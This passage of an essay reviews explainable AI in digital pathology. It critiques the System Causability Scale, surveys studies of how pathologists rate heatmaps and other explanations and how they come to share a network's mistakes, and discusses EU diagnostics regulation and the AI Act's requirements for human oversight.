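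The sum also gives causality very little weight. Only items 1 and 5 mention causes, and the rest would suit a questionnaire on almost any kind of explanation. A doctor who strongly disagreed that the explanations helped with causality, but strongly agreed with everything else, would give a score of 46/50 = 0.92, which is higher than the Framingham tool's score. Agreement is also always the favourable answer, whereas Brooke's scale alternates positive and negative statements, so people who tend to agree with whatever they read will raise the causability score.

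A more basic objection is that users rate their own understanding and may be mistaken about it. The Framingham doctor strongly agreed that the explanations helped with causality, but the tool predicts risk, and a good predictor need not be a cause. Being on treatment for high blood pressure, for instance, can indicate that a patient is at high risk without causing that risk. To find out whether the doctor understood this, a researcher would have to ask questions with right and wrong answers.

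Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI*, object that both Holzinger's scale and Brooke's put brevity before validity. To develop their own questionnaire on how well people understand a model's input features, they held expert interviews and focus groups, ran a pilot study and tested the structure of the answers from 1,440 participants. The 2020 paper on Holzinger's scale had only one rater and one tool. Rossberg and colleagues acknowledge that their questionnaire also measures perceived understanding, so careful validation doesn't by itself solve the problem of self-report.

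Holzinger and his co-authors presented the scale only as a simple and rapid tool, and they say it captures how useful a user perceives an explanation to be. They wrote that an evaluation study in medicine was under way and that they were convinced the scale would help researchers. Their limited claim for the scale is a fair reply to the complaint about brevity, but it doesn't justify treating the score as a measure of causal understanding, even though the definition of causability suggests that reading.

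### The scale in other hands

Attanasio and Mortezapour (2025), in *Quality of explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users*, translated the scale into Italian with the help of its main developer and asked 15 experts whether each item was necessary. They calculated a content validity ratio for each item, (n − N/2)/(N/2), where N is the number of experts and n is the number who called the item necessary, and set the cut-off at 0.49. Item 8, on whether most people would learn quickly, scored 0.08, and they dropped it. They also reworded items 1, 3 and 5.

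The causality item was kept with a ratio of 0.55, the lowest of the nine remaining items. But 15 experts cannot produce a ratio of 0.55, since 11 votes give 0.47 and 12 give 0.60, so it is unclear whether the item really passed. The Italian score is the sum of the ratings divided by 45. If the Framingham doctor's other ratings stayed the same, the score would rise from 0.86 to 40/45 = 0.89, so results from the two versions are not interchangeable. Attanasio and Mortezapour advise caution because they did not test whether people give the same answers on a second occasion.

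The most detailed reliability figures come from cancer care. In *Modification and Validation of the System Causability Scale* (2024), four specialists at two German hospitals, two per case, rated treatment recommendations from the hospitals' tumour boards and from ChatGPT-4 for 40 fictitious patients with urological cancers. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.90 for the boards' recommendations and 0.74 for ChatGPT-4's. However, the researchers counted ratings within one point of each other as agreement, so "neutral" matched "agree", and the four raters belonged to the study team. The team then reworded nine of the ten items to suit treatment advice. The new version was more reliable, but it is less certain to measure causability.

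In *Measuring the Usability and Quality of Explanations*, Alabi, Almangush and colleagues (2022) tested a website they had built, which uses a neural network to predict whether early tongue cancer will return in or near its original site. The 11 raters were five cancer researchers, three machine learning researchers, a radiologist, a surgeon and a pathologist, though Attanasio and Mortezapour describe them all as pathologists. Alabi and colleagues report an average score of 0.74, although their item table adds up to 404 of 550 points, or 0.73. The items on causal factors, on understanding causality and on further references tied for the lowest rating.

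Some of those ratings don't concern explanations. Alabi and colleagues changed item 3 from adjusting the level of detail to adjusting the values of the prognostic parameters, which is how a user enters a patient's data. They changed item 5 to a question about whether the predictions helped with causality. They also treated the scale as running from 0 to 1 and proposed redesigning any tool that scores below 0.5. They acknowledge that their sample was small and that people can easily misread this type of scale.

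The most damaging result for the scale comes from *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025), which studies networks that first predict concepts people can recognise, then use them to reach an answer. In one experiment, 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology diagnosed skin conditions with a network that reported concepts such as "plaque" and "scale". They could move a slider to change a concept and see the effect on the diagnosis, which is close to the "what if" interface Holzinger wants. They gave the network an overall causability score of 0.68. Furby and colleagues call that average and wrongly cite the 2020 paper in support, but it equals 3.4 points per item, a little above neutral. The causality item scored 3.00 and tied for last place.

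Half of these experts also had saliency maps. They rated their understanding of the explanations higher than the others did (4.20 against 3.33) but rated the causality item lower (2.80 against 3.17). This pattern fits Holzinger's view that highlighting pixels is not enough, but with only five or six answers per group, it could easily be due to chance.

In the other experiment, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with advice from a network. One group saw the moves suggested by an accurate network but no explanations, yet its score was 0.74. The best-rated group, which saw the concepts, reached 0.78, and some groups with both concepts and sliders also scored 0.74. Furby and colleagues suggest that the scores were similar because each participant rated only one version. Even so, people rated explanations they had never received, presumably because they liked the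 advice. By Holzinger's own condition, there was nothing to measure in that group, and no item on the questionnaire would reveal this. Researchers who use it need at least a comparison group that gets no explanations.

*Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* describes a more modest use of the scale, in which the answers were a starting point for detailed interviews. Domain experts filled in an adapted version after each round of work with a software agent. If an expert gives the causality item a 3, an interviewer can ask what was missing from the explanation, which a total score out of 50 doesn't show.

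## Explanations in diagnostic use, regulation and human oversight

Pathologists who use AI remain responsible for the diagnosis. Plass and colleagues argue that pathologists need to understand what led to the software's result to take this responsibility. In their view, current explanation methods are only a first step towards that understanding, so pathologists also need interactive interfaces in which they can ask "why" and "what if". The argument depends on all of these premises, some of which are much better supported than others.

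### Responsibility and validation

Zerbe, Schwen and colleagues (2024) start from the same premise in *Joining Forces for Pathology Diagnostics with AI Assistance*, which reports on EMPAIA, a German project with an Austrian sister project that worked on bringing AI into pathology laboratories. They write that pathologists have "an inherent need for information" that helps them judge, because pathologists make the decisions and are responsible for them.

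But the manufacturer is solely responsible for a device and its design, according to *Medical devices*, a page by the Austrian regulator BASG. If a network miscounts cells because its maker trained it on slides from a single laboratory, the maker is at fault for the error, and the pathologist is responsible only for relying on the count when there was reason to doubt it. Pathologists therefore need to understand enough to recognise a doubtful result, which is much less than an account of how the network works. Plass and colleagues also describe the clinical purpose of explanations this narrowly, as helping pathologists decide whether to rely on a recommendation, especially one they disagree with.

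Perhaps even that doesn't require an explanation. Pathologists rely on stains and molecular tests without tracing every reaction, because other people have validated the method. A network that has passed thorough clinical tests could arguably deserve the same trust. The industry association COCIR comes close to this view in *Artificial Intelligence in EU Medical Device Legislation* (2021), which argues that existing EU rules on devices and data protection are already enough to keep medical AI safe and effective throughout its life. COCIR represents companies that must follow these rules, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the comparison with laboratory tests is still a good one.

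The main reply is that test results hold only for data similar to the test data. Plass and colleagues cite a melanoma recognition network whose predictions were associated with surgeons' marks on the skin. In pathology, the patient's age, the date of preparation or the type of scanner could mislead a network in the same way, and a pathologist would find this harder to notice.

Better tests would catch some of these failures too. EMPAIA built a validation set of over 200 slides from 22 lung cancer cases, stained with eight antibodies. Five scanners digitised every slide, producing more than 1,000 images, so an application that fails on one type of scanner should be easy to spot. When EMPAIA's partner laboratories tried applications, one application gave inadequate results in a single laboratory, possibly because of that laboratory's scanner, and another gave obviously inadequate results in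 several. The users could see this from the results themselves.

A wrong but plausible result is hard to catch on a slide unlike any in the test set, because validation did not cover such slides. An explanation might reveal the error if it shows what the network relied on and the pathologist can recognise a bad reason.

### Five kinds of explanation for a cell count

In *The Explainability Paradox*, Evans, Retzlaff and colleagues (2022) asked people in the field what they thought of such explanations. They describe their work as the first mixed-methods study of how users interact with current explanation techniques in digital pathology. Müller was a co-author and Holzinger was the last author. The example task was counting cells that test positive for Ki-67, a marker of cell growth. The Ki-67 index is the percentage of tumour nuclei that are stained.

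The study covered five kinds of explanation.

| Kind | What it shows for Ki-67 |
|---|---|
| Saliency map | Which pixels mattered most for one cell or for a whole region |
| Concept attribution | How much features such as a nucleus's colour or area contributed |
| Prototypes | Typical examples of cells the network calls positive and negative |
| Counterfactuals | Images between a positive and a negative cell, with the network's answer for each |
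| Trust scores | Cells the network is unsure about, marked for review |

According to Masaryk University's lecture slides *Explainable AI*, 25 people answered the questionnaire: 12 consultants, 6 researchers, 4 pathologists in training and 3 technicians. They answered four rating questions about each of seven examples, which included two versions each of saliency maps and counterfactuals. The in-between images for the counterfactuals were mock-ups made with morphing software, according to the description of the study's code, Ecosyste.ms' *xai-in-digital-pathology*. Respondents were therefore judging what a "what if" explanation might look like rather than using one to diagnose a patient.

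Evans and colleagues report that the study revealed "challenging dilemmas" for developers. In their 2023 review, Plass and colleagues, who include most of the same people, warn based on the study that an ambiguous post hoc explanation can unintentionally encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to favour whatever supports an existing belief. Zerbe and colleagues, apparently describing the same survey, add that pathologists preferred explanations similar to those another pathologist would give, and that some misinterpreted the explanations of how the software had outlined structures in the image.

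These findings pose a problem for anyone who designs explanations, because pathologists most welcome explanations that sound like a colleague's, but the network may have reached its result in a very different way. Different saliency techniques also often give different maps for the same image, so a pathologist who sees only one map can't know whether another would have highlighted other cells.

### Pathologists rate heatmaps

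In *Do explainable AI (XAI) methods improve the acceptance of AI* (2025), Manz, Bäcker and colleagues, a group in Augsburg with no authors from Graz, compared several of these techniques. They trained a network to assign Gleason grades to prostate tissue and displayed its results with heatmaps computed in five ways. All 15 pathologists in the hospital's department evaluated between one and five slides each, 44 evaluations in total, and rated each method from 1 to 5.

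Grad-CAM++, which highlights broad regions, did best. It scored 3.95 on whether the marked areas matched the regions of interest and 3.89 on whether the explanation was transparent and understandable. The method ranked last overall, which marks fine detail, scored 3.30 and 3.25. The pathologists agreed that the explanations were helpful in 29 of the 44 evaluations, and that they made the AI more trustworthy in 27.

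These favourable opinions don't establish that heatmaps increase acceptance, because nobody used the network without them. The 44 evaluations are also not independent, since some pathologists contributed several. Manz and colleagues call the work a pilot study and want larger studies.

A more serious difficulty is that the ratings can favour misleading heatmaps over accurate ones. If the network had graded a slide by a staining flaw, a heatmap that correctly showed this would get a low rating, because the marked area would not match what the pathologist considered relevant. A misleading heatmap that highlighted the tumour would get a higher rating.

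This worry is more concrete because of a software error during the study, which inverted one of the two heatmaps for the older Grad-CAM method so that it highlighted the areas the network had used least. Grad-CAM still ranked second. Manz and colleagues conclude that pathologists like methods that mark wide regions, which may well be right, but the ranking also suggests that the pathologists were not judging whether the heatmaps showed what the network had used. However, they preferred the other Grad-CAM heatmap, which did not have this error, in 33 of the 44 evaluations, so the high ranking may mostly reflect that one.

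Some participants struggled to distinguish the network's grade from the explanation of that grade. The colours added to the confusion because pathologists expected red to mean malignant tissue, but on one type of heatmap it meant high relevance.

Manz and colleagues also chose ten slides on which the network's grading was generally accurate. Their study therefore provides little evidence about cases where the network is wrong, which is when a responsible pathologist most needs an explanation. They list this as a question for further research.

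### When the software shares the pathologist's mistake

*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) did include wrong advice. Its 28 participants, 25 of them pathologists, estimated what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells. Laboratories need this figure before a molecular test because a sample with too little tumour DNA can produce a false negative. Participants judged 20 images unaided, and again at least two weeks later with an estimate from a real network, which was highly accurate on about half of the images. In each round, they had a ten-second timer for half of the images.

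Rosbach and colleagues were interested in cases where a participant's original estimate and the network's estimate were wrong in the same direction. They first found that the further apart these two estimates were, the further the participant's final answer stayed from the network's. That alone doesn't demonstrate bias, because someone who always settled halfway between the two estimates would produce the same pattern.

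They therefore modelled the final answer as

final = constant + a × (own first estimate) + b × (network's estimate)

and compared the weights a and b in two sets of cases. When the network's estimate was more than 15 percentage points from the participant's own, the weights were about equal, at 0.47 for the participant's estimate and 0.43 for the network's. When the two were within 15 points and wrong in the same direction, the participant's estimate had a weight of 0.25 and the network's had 0.60. Participants were also more confident in these cases, at 3.87 out of 5 against 3.24, although their answers were wrong.

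The difference in weights is large, but part of it may come from how Rosbach and colleagues selected the cases. The second set includes only cases where the original estimate, the network's estimate and the final answer all erred in the same direction, while the first set has no such restriction. Selecting cases partly by their final answer can shift the weights even if nobody is biased. It is also hard to separate the influence of two estimates that are always close together. The higher confidence is easier to believe, since most people feel surer when a second opinion agrees with them.

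Time pressure unexpectedly weakened the link between agreement and reliance but increased reliance on the network overall. Participants moved on average 55% of the way towards its estimate with the timer and 49% without it. Rosbach and colleagues suspect that hurried pathologists accept advice whether or not it fits their own view, which would also be a bias.

The advice came with an explanation, a prototype of each cell type, which the researchers modelled on the work of Evans and colleagues. Participants could also display coloured dots marking every cell the network had detected. These aids evidently didn't prevent shared mistakes, but since every participant had them, the experiment can't show whether they made such mistakes more or less common. Rosbach and colleagues mention that explanations may have increased trust in the network.

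### Asking "why" and "what if"

Plass and colleagues want an interface that gives explanations on request and lets the pathologist correct the software, all without slowing down the main task. In the Ki-67 example, the pathologist would see every cell the network had counted as positive and could click on the wrong ones.

That last condition will be difficult to meet. Users in EMPAIA's partner laboratories found it cumbersome to correct results by hand, and analyses often took so long that some users selected regions too small to be meaningful. Zerbe and colleagues still consider interfaces for exploring causal relations essential, but say these interfaces need more research and innovation. None of these studies tested whether asking "what if" questions leads to better diagnoses from slides. The closest experiment, the dermatology one with sliders for changing concepts, produced ratings only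 slightly above neutral.

People ask "why" when something surprises them, and better software wouldn't change that. A pathologist who disagrees with the network has a reason to open the explanation, but one who has made the same mistake as the network doesn't. Pathologists are therefore least likely to request explanations in the cases that Rosbach and colleagues studied. An interface could show the reasons before the result, or ask for the pathologist's own estimate first, but either would add time to every slide.

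The case for keeping a person involved also depends on what that person contributes. Plass and colleagues write that a human-in-the-loop can "sometimes – not always" add experience and conceptual knowledge that the best algorithms still lack. Since they published this in 2023, AI has become much better at working with medical context. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a system that works through a case by asking questions and ordering tests. It correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard published cases, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

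In the liver biopsy described earlier, the pathologist ended by asking about the patient's drinking because the slide didn't contain the answer. A system like Microsoft's can ask that question too, so people may no longer be the only ones who look for missing context.

The comparison is limited because the cases were simulations and nobody had to read a slide. The system presumably received any tissue findings in words, after a pathologist had examined the tissue. Specialists might also have done better than generalists. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish outcomes for patients and that a hospital study is to follow. The supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in *Nature Medicine*, similarly concludes from recent trials that AI can match or outperform clinicians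 on selected reasoning tasks, but that most of the studies used simulated cases and don't establish safety in real care. The premise that people supply missing context still looks reasonable for slide reading, though it now needs evidence for each task.

### Two cases under the EU's diagnostics regulation

The Graz group also argues that makers of diagnostic AI need explanations to get their products approved. In the EU, software that analyses whole slide images for diagnosis falls under the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation (IVDR), which covers tests of samples from the human body. In *Explainability and causability for artificial intelligence-supported medical image analysis*, Müller, Holzinger, Zatloukal and colleagues (2022) pointed out that the regulation explicitly includes software and that this poses major challenges for diagnostic products.

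Plass and colleagues read the IVDR as requiring three kinds of evidence. For scientific validity, the maker must prove a link between the software's output and the patient's condition. For analytical performance, the maker must show that the software produces accurate output across its whole intended use, including with different stains, different scanners and flaws such as air bubbles. For clinical performance, medical experts must use the software in studies, which also test whether its interface supports their decisions.

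The review illustrates scientific validity with two cases, following a distinction that Müller and colleagues had drawn. In the first, software calculates the Ki-67 index, the percentage of tumour nuclei that stain for Ki-67. Scientists have already established what the index indicates, so the maker can cite their studies, but it still has to show that the software calculates the percentage correctly. The software can mark each nucleus as positive or negative on the slide and calculate the percentage from these marks, which a pathologist can then check.

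This case is convincing, but it needs very little explanation in the usual sense. The marks show which nuclei the network counted, but not why it classified a nucleus as positive. The pathologist doesn't need to know why, because anyone trained to read the stain can see whether the answer is right. A black box is acceptable here as long as its output can be verified in small pieces.

No such check exists in the second case, the survival algorithm that led experts to tumour-associated fat. Its maker could not cite earlier studies and would first need independent validation of the feature, which has not yet been done.

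Plass and colleagues also state that proving a link between the output and the patient's condition is impossible with a black box. That seems too strong. Researchers could test in independent groups of patients whether the algorithm's unexplained risk score predicts survival. If it did, they would have the link that, according to the review, the regulation requires. The explanation was valuable because it suggested a feature that pathologists can look for themselves and biologists can investigate, but the justification for using the algorithm would come from the validation study.

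Validating the feature might not validate the algorithm, because the algorithm's score may have depended on something else in the high-risk images. A maker who relied on studies of it would still have to show that the score depends on the feature.

Explanations have a clearer role in analytical performance. They can help developers find out why software fails on certain slides, or whether it has learned a shortcut such as the skin markings. Developers do this work before a pathologist uses the product, and they have time to compare several methods.

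### The AI Act and the limits of oversight

The EU's AI Act adds general requirements for high-risk AI, including human oversight. The law firm Taylor Wessing reports that AI-enabled in vitro diagnostics remain under these high-risk rules after the May 2026 political agreement on changes to the Act. Those changes became law in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*. According to the law firm CMS, the high-risk rules will now apply to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. The previous date was 2 August 2027, according to the business federation FEDIL.

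The amended AI Act allows the European Commission to limit particular duties, including human oversight under Article 14, where device law already protects patients equally well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to adopt the necessary acts, according to the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. A separate proposal of December 2025, described by Mondaq, would make the device regulations the main law for medical AI. Makers of pathology software can therefore expect oversight requirements but do not yet know which law will define them.

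Holzinger and his colleagues have become less confident about what oversight can achieve. In *Is human oversight to AI systems still possible?*, an editorial on AI in the life sciences, Holzinger, Zatloukal and Müller (2025) write that the complexity of large neural networks and generative AI makes them harder for people to understand. They concede that complete oversight "may no longer be viable in certain contexts", but think that collaboration between people and AI, together with trustworthy design, can still preserve accountability and safety.

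Accepting that some systems are too complex to understand is a significant concession for a group that bases the need for explanations on the doctor's responsibility. If responsibility requires understanding, pathologists can't be fully responsible for what those systems contribute. Either laboratories should not use them, or part of the responsibility has to move to the people who design, test and approve them. The second option makes validation more important than it was in the original argument.

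Formal oversight can also fail when a system is simple enough to understand. Schloss Dagstuhl reports that experts at a workshop on oversight discussed how to avoid situations in which accepting an AI's suggestion is much easier than raising a well-founded objection. A pathologist with a long list of cases often faces this situation, and an explanation that takes a minute to read makes objecting even slower.
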